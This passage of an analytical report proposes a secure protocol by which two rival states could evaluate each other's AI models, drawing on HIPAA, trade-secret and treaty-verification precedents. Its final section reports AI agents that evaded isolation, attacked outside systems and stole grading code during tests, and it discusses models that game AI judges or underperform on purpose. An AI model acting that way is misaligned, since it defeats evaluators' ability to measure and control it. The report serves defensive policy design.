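The certificate may no longer exist. The Fierce Healthcare article *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* reports that in February 2026 CHAI was rebranding the programme and had told participating companies to stop calling themselves certified. CHAI's page on EscrowAI still uses the word. One start-up told Fierce Healthcare that some companies share revenue with CHAI, which would give CHAI a financial reason to keep them in the programme.

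The US government is unlikely to give CHAI's decisions more force. The then deputy health secretary said of CHAI, "They don't speak for us," according to *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition* in Becker's Hospital Review.

### Fines and prison sentences

Public law can reach people who never signed a contract, and it adds penalties that private parties cannot impose. These are the main criminal maximums for the kinds of information discussed so far:

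| Offence | Longest prison sentence | Standard maximum fine for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawfully disclosing personal information held by the UK's statistics authority | 2 years | No limit |
| Wilfully disclosing confidential US statistical records | 5 years | $250,000 |
| Misusing US health records for gain or to do harm | 10 years | $250,000 |
| Stealing a US trade secret for commercial advantage | 10 years | $250,000 |
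| Stealing a US trade secret for a foreign government | 15 years | $5 million |

Actual sentences can be far lower. In 2010 Huping Zhou, a former researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, received four months in prison for looking at patients' records without permission. Desai and colleagues observed that statistics offices hardly ever prosecute researchers. The offices usually withdraw researchers' access instead.

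HIPAA also has civil penalties for organisations. HIPAA Journal lists a minimum of $145 for a violation the organisation did not know about and an annual cap of $2,190,294. The cap applies separately to each rule the organisation breaks, and HHS has used lower caps for less serious violations since 2019. HHS last adjusted its penalties for inflation in January 2026 (*Annual Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment*, 2026), and the White House budget office cancelled the next adjustment that April (Verisk, *The Office of Management and Budget Cancels CMPs Inflation Adjustments for 2026*), so these figures probably still apply.

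HHS has used these powers to punish organisations for missing contracts as well as for leaks. In 2018 the health insurer Anthem paid $16 million, or about 20 cents a person, after hackers stole the records of almost 79 million people. In 2016 a North Carolina clinic, Raleigh Orthopaedic, paid $750,000 because it had given a contractor the X-rays of 17,300 patients to digitise without first signing a business associate agreement.

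### Trade secrets

An algorithm owner can sue someone who steals its model even if the two have no contract. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the owner must show that it took reasonable steps to keep the model secret and that the secrecy had economic value. Using an enclave and banning reverse engineering would help to prove that it took such steps. The court can order the thief to stop using the secret and to pay for the losses. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the court can raise the total award to as much as three times the damages.

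These awards can be large. In 2020 a Chicago jury awarded Motorola Solutions about $765 million against Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios, for stealing trade secrets and copying code. Three engineers had taken thousands of Motorola's files when they moved to Hytera. A judge later reduced the award.

Secret test questions fit this law less well. An auditing firm that sells evaluations could argue that its prompts have economic value. A government's questions about biological weapons are valuable for other reasons, and the government would more likely rely on its espionage laws.

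### Broken privacy promises

The FTC can act against a company that deceives consumers about what it does with their data. The online counselling service BetterHelp promised to keep its users' health information private, then gave their e-mail addresses to Facebook and other companies for advertising. It hashed the addresses first, but Facebook could still match them to its own users. BetterHelp agreed in 2023 to pay $7.8 million, mostly for refunds. GoodRx, which offers discounts on medicines, paid $1.5 million the same year for failing to report that it had shared health information without permission.

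Law360 reports that in 2024 the FTC ordered X-Mode and InMarket, which had collected people's locations, to delete the data and any products built from it, unless the companies obtained consent or removed identifying information. If a court could impose the same remedy on a developer that had trained a model on stolen test questions, the developer might lose the model, which would hurt far more than most fines.

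The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. Once a company is under an order, each violation can cost it up to $53,088, and the penalties add up quickly for a company with millions of users. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating an earlier order, in a case that followed the Cambridge Analytica reports. The FTC could in principle bring a deception case against a vendor that advertised an enclave as tamper-proof when the chip maker excluded physical attacks.

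### Whether enclaves shorten the paperwork

BeeKeeperAI has promised to cut the time hospitals spend on contracts and approvals by at least half. HIPAA makes that harder because it requires certain contract clauses whatever technology is used. HHS said in its 2016 guidance on cloud computing that a company storing encrypted patient records is a business associate even if it has no key to read them, so the hospital still needs an agreement with its cloud provider.

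An enclave may give lawyers less to argue about when it comes to the return of records, but they then have to settle who checks the attestation, who holds the keys and how quickly someone must install a security update. They also have to decide who pays if a processor flaw causes a leak, since the chip maker is not normally a party to the contract.

AWS describes how Nielsen, an audience measurement company, automated the creation of clean rooms for advertising agencies. The software starts only after Nielsen and the agency have completed a form as part of their data agreement. AWS does not say how long the agreement takes, so this is weak evidence of a legal bottleneck, but it is consistent with OpenMined's experience that agreements and code review take longer than computing.

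Standard contracts may save more time than enclaves. HHS publishes sample clauses for business associate agreements, and its *Limited Data Set* confirms that a hospital can combine such an agreement with a data use agreement. A vendor with an accepted template could plausibly sign its tenth hospital much faster than its first. To show that the enclave saved the time, someone would have to compare it with ordinary data sharing under an equally standard contract, and BeeKeeperAI has not published such a comparison.

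### What the legal backstop depends on

Damages, fines and prison sentences need a court with power over whoever cheated. A US court can seize a company's American assets, but states are generally immune from one another's courts, with exceptions such as commercial dealings. A state can prosecute an individual spy only if it can take the spy into custody.

In 2018 Belgium extradited Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, to the United States. A jury convicted him of trying to steal aircraft engine technology, and in 2022 he received 20 years in prison. He returned to China in November 2024 in a prisoner exchange between the United States and China.

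Suspending someone's access does not require a court. For example, Google can close an advertiser's account, and the ONS can turn away a researcher. But the threat of suspension deters only those who want to come back, and state A might be glad to avoid another test.

All of these sanctions also depend on someone noticing the breach. Motorola sued in 2017, about nine years after the engineers left with its files. Copied test questions would be even harder to detect, because the originals stay in place and an unusually good score could be the result of a better model.

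Companies that rent out mailing lists can partly detect misuse by adding a few invented people at real addresses. If an unexpected letter arrives for one of them, the company knows that someone has reused the list. State B could similarly put deliberately wrong answers to some questions in its answer key. If State A's later models gave the same wrong answers, that would be good evidence of a leak. This method would not catch a thief who used the questions only to learn what B knew.

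Finally, damages work only if money can repair the loss. An advertiser can put a price on lost customers, and an algorithm owner can at least estimate what a stolen model cost to build. A patient whose HIV status becomes public can receive compensation but cannot make the information private again. Similarly, if B's questions revealed a way to make a pathogen more contagious, payment from A would not remove the danger.

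## What carries over to AI evaluation between states

States A and B have no court above them, so they cannot copy a corporate arrangement in full, but they can borrow parts of several. The table compares seven existing arrangements on the five questions.

| | Who may take part? | Who approves the code? | Where does it run? | What may leave? | What happens to a cheat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscrowAI (hospitals) | A developer and a hospital that agree on a project | The hospital accepts the run without reading the code | An enclave in the hospital's cloud account | A performance report | Contract claims and privacy fines |
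| AWS Clean Rooms (advertisers) | Companies with accounts | The data's owners, if they choose to | AWS's servers | Totals above a threshold, sometimes lists of customers | Suspension and contract claims |
| ONS (researchers) | Accredited people | Nobody in advance | The ONS's secure system | Results that two people have checked | Loss of access, rarely prosecution |
| OpenSAFELY (researchers) | Approved projects | Review is optional, but the code becomes public | Data centres of the GP software companies | Checked tables and graphs | Public exposure |
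| Clean teams (merging companies) | Named people outside sales and pricing | No code | A virtual data room | Summaries that lawyers have cleared | Damages and gun-jumping fines |
| COSMIC (banks) | Six large banks | No code | The regulator's platform | Information on suspicious customers | The regulator's penalties |
| Gemini test (AI) | Google and two evaluators | Both sides, with some of Google's code unread | An enclave on Google's cloud | The model's full responses | Unpublished agreements and lost reputation |

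All seven precedents combine several controls, and a court or regulator can step in if those controls fail. They differ most in how much dishonesty they are designed to handle. The ONS mainly guards against mistakes, while EscrowAI is built for two sides that would rather not trust each other at all. The Gemini test was the only one in which the work ran on the algorithm owner's computers. Neither state would agree to use the other's data centre on those terms.

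### Controls that need only mutual checking

Code hashes carry over best. Each state can compute a program's hash on its own computer, with its own software, and compare the result with the other side's. Attestation is harder because it also depends on the chip's maker. Teams from the two states could rely less on attestation by loading the programs together from disks that both have checked.

Mock data carry over too. B can invent questions in the right format, and A's engineers can use them to get the model running. B would have to keep these questions bland, since realistic ones would show A what B is worried about.

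The states could also adopt the rule that code runs only after both sides approve it. Approval would have to be final once the run began. Otherwise, if A suspected a bad score, it could withdraw its approval by claiming to have found a problem with B's code.

A fixed report format works even if neither state trusts the other's intentions, because a short report can carry only a few bits, whatever is hidden in it. Adding random noise is harder, because if B supplied the random numbers, it could choose them to carry a message or to push the score up or down. Each state could instead supply its own random numbers for the program to combine, so that neither would control the result.

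### Controls that need something states lack

Damages and fines work only if there is a court, somebody notices the breach, and money can repair the harm. Other controls depend on a partner who wants to work together again, a host that both sides trust, or checkers whose good faith nobody doubts.

States have verified agreements without these advantages before. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* argues that insisting on rebuilding trust before cooperating is a mistake, because Cold War arms control relied on seismic monitoring, satellites and inspections instead of waiting for trust. Three treaty practices come close to what A and B need.

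### The Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality rules

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, international inspectors enter chemical plants that have trade secrets. The Convention's Confidentiality Annex governs how the inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), handles what they learn. The OPCW may ask only for information it needs, has to classify it by sensitivity, and may show it only to staff whose work requires it. Employees sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. After a serious leak, the director-general can waive the responsible employee's immunity so that a national court can try the case, but the OPCW itself accepts no liability.

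The convention also lets members limit what inspectors can see. One member can demand a "challenge inspection" of another at short notice. The host may then cover sensitive equipment, log off its computers and restrict chemical analysis to checking whether certain listed chemicals are present. This last restriction works much like a pass-or-fail report.

A commission of 20 people nominated by member states considers disputes between a state and the OPCW over leaks. It can mediate but cannot fine anyone, and it appears never to have received a case. Perhaps the rules work well, or perhaps states do not notice leaks or see little point in complaining. Challenge inspections are also untested, since no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Routine inspections are better evidence of how well the rules work. Inspectors watched the destruction of every declared stockpile, which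 finished in 2023, and no state seems to have considered their handling of secrets bad enough to bring a case.

Other parts of the OPCW's record are less encouraging. In 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian intelligence officers who had parked a car full of hacking equipment next to the organization's headquarters. Any body that held B's questions or A's weights would attract similar espionage. When the OPCW found that Syria had used chemical weapons after joining, the members suspended Syria's voting rights, a mild penalty for a serious breach.

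### Shared equipment in nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civil plants to weapons. In some plants it shares cameras and detectors with a regional inspectorate, or uses instruments that belong to the plant's operator. It must still reach its own conclusions, so it needs to know that nobody has altered the data. Its cameras sit in enclosures that show whether someone has opened them, and they add a cryptographic signature to every picture. The IAEA can then detect a substituted picture even if someone else owns the cables.

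Argentina and Brazil, which had both run secret enrichment programmes, set up a joint inspectorate in 1991. In addition to the IAEA's visits, each country's inspectors visit the other's plants, so each country has a reason to treat the other's inspectors properly.

In 2004 Brazil hid the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant behind panels to protect their design. After months of argument, the IAEA accepted a compromise that let inspectors see more of the surrounding pipes and measure the uranium going in and coming out, but not see the centrifuges. A would want similar terms that let B measure its model's answers but not look inside the model.

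The IAEA cannot force a state to stay under inspection. In December 2002 North Korea broke the seals and disabled the cameras at its reactor and expelled the inspectors, and less than four years later it tested a nuclear bomb. The seals and cameras at least made the breach obvious. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that the IAEA mostly leaves enforcement to states and has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

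### Information barriers in warhead verification

The closest parallel to double-blind evaluation is the inspection of nuclear warheads. A state that agrees to dismantle a warhead may have to prove that a sealed container holds a real warhead, but a full measurement of its radiation would reveal design secrets. An information barrier takes the measurement, compares it with agreed criteria and shows only a green or red light. In August 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos demonstrated an information barrier to Russian visitors, using a classified plutonium component. The equipment checked six properties, and the visitors saw only the lights.

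The host has to trust that the information barrier will not leak its measurements of the warhead, and the inspector has to trust that nobody has rigged it to give a passing result. One solution is to build several copies from a joint design. The inspector chooses at random which copy to use and which to take away and dismantle. The copy that measured the warhead stays with the host. Britain and Norway began developing an information barrier together in 2007, partly to find out whether a country without nuclear weapons could trust the result.

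Simple electronics make this much easier. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser at Princeton built an information barrier around the 6502, a 1975 processor with about 3,500 transistors. Experts can examine a chip that small, and its makers could hardly have planned to sabotage warhead inspections decades later. NVIDIA's H100 has 80 billion transistors, so nobody could examine it as thoroughly.

No treaty has yet used an information barrier to confirm that a warhead is genuine. The technique has worked in demonstrations, but the participants wanted it to succeed, so they did not test it against a state trying to cheat.

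### Proposals for verifying AI agreements

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides an international AI agreement into rules, an institution that settles disputes and penalises violations, and technical checks. Researchers have focused mostly on the technical checks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to limit the scale of AI training, with extensive verification because the parties do not trust each other. Testing one model once is a much smaller undertaking than an agreement of this kind.

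Several groups have considered using enclaves for AI evaluation. *Attestable Audits* (2025) built a prototype that runs a test in an AWS enclave and publishes the signed result, so that users can check that they are using an audited model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes secure evaluation as nearly solved in theory for basic tests, but expresses doubt that existing hardware is secure enough to use between states. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also concludes that enclaves need more research before they can be used this way. It adds that if someone breaks an encryption method built into a chip, the only remedy is to replace the chip.

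Baker and colleagues suggest relying on a guarded room as well. In their "trusted cluster", the inspecting state supplies, secures and operates the computers. The inspected state controls everything that leaves the room, and can surround it with a metal screen that blocks radio signals, search people as they leave and supervise what appears on the monitors.

This is a sensible division of labour. B knows its own computers will calculate the score correctly. A does not have to trust those computers, because even if they secretly copy the weights, the copy is useless to B unless it leaves the room.

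A trusted cluster cannot show whether A brought the right model. Baker and colleagues propose that A declare which model it uses in its data centres, and that random samples of the work be rerun to check whether the declared model gives the same results. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records the traffic between a data centre and the outside world for such checks. Amodo, an engineering firm that makes this equipment, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is building a pilot system for recomputing work on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips, but the article gives no results.

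### What governments have agreed so far

Friendly governments already test models together. UK AISI (2026) describes a network of official institutes from ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Singapore, but not China. In one joint exercise, the institutes tested AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers. They used public test questions and focused on method rather than scores. UK AISI cites an earlier finding that small changes in method can greatly affect the results. Before testing, rivals would need to agree on details such as how many attempts the model gets, because either side could later blame those details for a score it disliked.

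Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported in September that the United States and China would hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that the leaders' summit that month ended without a formal AI agreement. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the dialogue was to include sharing methods for testing models. Sharing methods is useful, but it does not require either government to expose a model or a secret test question.

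It is also unclear who would carry out a joint test. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither government has put one institution clearly in charge of evaluating advanced models. A US executive order of June 2026 began a classified process for evaluating cyber abilities, but companies take part voluntarily. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported on 17 November 2026 that neither side had said publicly who would staff the incident channel.

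### A draft arrangement

A and B could combine the controls that survive with the treaty practices as follows:

1. **Rehearsal.** The two states go through the whole procedure with a public model and public questions, then repeat it with an old model that A has withdrawn from use.
2. **Site.** A neutral state lends a building but sends nobody inside. B's staff run the computers in an inner room. A's staff control the outer room, the metal screen and the only door. Nobody enters the inner room without someone from the other side.
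3. **Hardware.** B delivers 20 identical servers. A draws lots to decide which ones to use and takes ten of the others apart.
4. **Code.** Each side reads the other's code and checks its hash. A may black out lines that reveal the model's design if they use only functions on an agreed list. Both sides then give their final approval.
5. **Run.** A brings the weights and B brings the questions on encrypted disks. The programs run in an enclave, which gives some protection if the guards make a mistake.
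6. **Report.** Both states receive the same short report at the same time, set in advance.
7. **Limit.** A model gets three runs. A run that either side stops counts as one of the three, and the report records that it failed.
8. **Disputes.** If A thinks a question was faulty, two people from each side may examine up to ten questions. B then retires those questions.
9. **Destruction.** Both sides watch a machine shred the disks and memory, including the chips' own memory.
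10. **Return test.** A tests one of B's models on the same terms.

The lottery in step 3 limits B's chances of getting A to use a doctored server. If the model fits on one server and B has tampered with one of the 20, there is a 5% chance that A uses that server and a 50% chance that it is among the ten A takes apart. Tampering with more servers does not help B, because A becomes more likely to find one. If a larger model needed four servers, B's chance of success would rise to 20%. At the $30,000 per H100 that Baker and colleagues cite, the chips in ten dismantled servers with eight chips each would cost $2.4 million, which is affordable for a state with an advanced AI industry. But the lottery does not protect against a flaw that the manufacturer put into every chip and that A's engineers cannot find.

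The report covers four subjects named in the states' agreement, such as biology and cyberattacks. Because the states name these subjects openly, the report cannot reveal B's more detailed list of concerns. It gives one of four results for each subject: below the limit, above the limit, too close to call, or test failed.

Suppose the limit in biology is 20% and the model answers 23% of 400 questions correctly. Its true rate on similar questions could plausibly be from 19% to 27%, so the reported result is "too close to call". A and B could publish in advance the number of questions, the settings and the rule for choosing between the four results. This would meet much of ISED's list of disclosures without lengthening the report.

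Each result has four possible values and so takes two bits, which means a report on four subjects carries eight bits and three reports carry 24. That is enough to pass A the answers to 12 multiple-choice questions with four options each, but less than a tenth of a 256-bit encryption key. A small device at the door could enforce the limit. It would accept four numbers from the servers, reject anything else and print the report at the set time. An old, simple processor like the 6502 could do this, so both sides could examine the only electronics that send anything out.

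If either state suspects a breach, tests in both directions stop. A commission investigates, with two members from each state and a fifth chosen by those four. It can ask for explanations and interview staff. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower schemes relatively simple to set up, and they count 1,254 listed contributors to one version of Google's Gemini. A small, loyal group could still keep a secret. If the commission finds a breach, the injured state may publish the finding and impose penalties both states agreed on beforehand, such as restrictions on exports of AI chips.

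Every term has a precedent of some kind, and every one has a weak point:

| Term | Where it comes from | Where it is weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal | The 2024 pilot with GPT-2 | Nobody has a reason to cheat when the material is public |
| B's computers behind A's door | Trusted clusters | A's guards surround B's questions and could seize them |
| Servers chosen by lot | Warhead information barriers | A flaw in every chip |
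| Hashes and two approvals | Fortanix and the Gemini test | Reviewers can miss harmful code |
| Short, fixed report | Output rules and the warhead inspectors' lights | It cannot explain a surprising result |
| Three runs | Limits on queries in advertising clean rooms | Technical faults may use up the runs |
| Small group for disputes | Antitrust clean teams | Its members remember the questions |
| Shredding | The deletion of copies in EscrowAI and after failed mergers | It does nothing about copies made earlier |
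| Commission | The Chemical Weapons Convention | It cannot force a state to cooperate |
| Return test | Argentina and Brazil | It fails if only one state has a model worth testing |

The neutral site partly addresses the risk of seizure. A's guards could still storm the inner room, but they would be doing so on another country's territory and in front of B's staff, so B would at least know that it had lost the questions.

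### Attackers with a state's budget

A hospital mostly has to guard against careless staff and ordinary criminals, but A and B each have intelligence agencies that could spend years preparing to attack one test. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that counts 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's security technologies of this kind. They also warn that, until much more research is done, states will probably be able to get around the technical checks described in the paper.

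One reply is that A already runs this risk, because its weights sit in its own data centres, where B's agencies can try to bribe an employee or break into the network. A screened room with one door and no outside connection could be safer than a data centre with thousands of users. This reply is persuasive about remote hacking but less so about people on site, because A does not normally invite B's engineers to work next to its best model.

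Letting skilled attackers try to defeat the arrangement before anyone depends on it would provide better evidence. According to Amodo, the start-up Lucid Computing runs a testbed where a government-funded team attacks verification equipment and publishes what it finds, including failures. A and B could each send a team to attack a copy of the site during the rehearsals. But both would have an incentive to keep their best attacks to themselves, so it would be only moderately reassuring if neither team reported a successful attack.

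### One leak of the weights

B can replace leaked questions, but if A's weights leak, B can keep the model permanently, copy it, remove its safeguards and use it against A. Even a 1% chance of this might outweigh everything A could gain from a good score.

The report is too short for B to send the weights out in it, so B would have to get a storage device past A's guards. A trillion-parameter model could fit on one or two hidden memory cards, so searches at the door matter at least as much as encryption. A could also reduce the damage from a theft by submitting a model only when it was about to release it or already had a better one. But B would then learn about the most dangerous models late, which defeats part of the purpose of the evaluation.

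This objection probably succeeds for a model that would be catastrophic in B's hands. A could reasonably refuse, at least until the arrangement had worked for several years with less valuable models. The objection is weaker when A's government also fears the model and wants credible proof that B's models are safe, because the return test then gives A proof it cannot get alone.

### A model that acts against its test

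The largest difference between the hospital cases and an interstate evaluation is that advanced AI agents sometimes look for the answer key, while a medical classifier only takes in a scan and returns a number.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to isolate were exchanging messages without permission, and that about 700 took part in the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), said five agents also obtained private grading code from its own research computers.

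B wants to hide its questions and grading code. A's model might try to obtain them without any instruction from A, and B would find it hard to believe that A had given none. The model could also damage B's computers or alter the score.

Trask and colleagues hope that fingerprint checks would stop such a model, but these checks would detect only changes to the software. If the model read the answer key through a function it had permission to use, the fingerprint would not change.

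Physical separation is a better defence. The model could run on one set of servers while the questions and grading code stayed on another. A simple link would pass one question across and one answer back, and the model's working memory would be cleared before the next question. The model would never have access to the whole test or the grading code. A and B should also confirm by hand that no cable or radio link leads outside. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems during tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

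Even with separation, the model could write answers designed to persuade the judge to pass it, if the judge is an AI. Multiple-choice questions avoid this but measure less. The model might also recognise the test and deliberately do badly. B could ask to first train the copy in the room on similar public questions, which can bring out abilities a model is hiding. A would lose little by agreeing, since the shredder destroys that copy afterwards.

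The states would also need a rule about blame, and the simplest is to hold A responsible for whatever its model does, whether or not anyone ordered it. The commission then wouldn't have to work out A's intentions, and A would have a strong reason to check the model's behaviour before bringing it. B could abuse the rule by designing questions to provoke an attack, so the commission would need to be able to read the questions in such a case.

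These defences work well for tests in which the model only answers questions, but much less well for cyber tests, because the model needs tools and a practice network to attack, and each tool is another possible way out. A and B could leave cyber tests out of the first agreement, but B would then learn little about whether the model could break into B's power grid.
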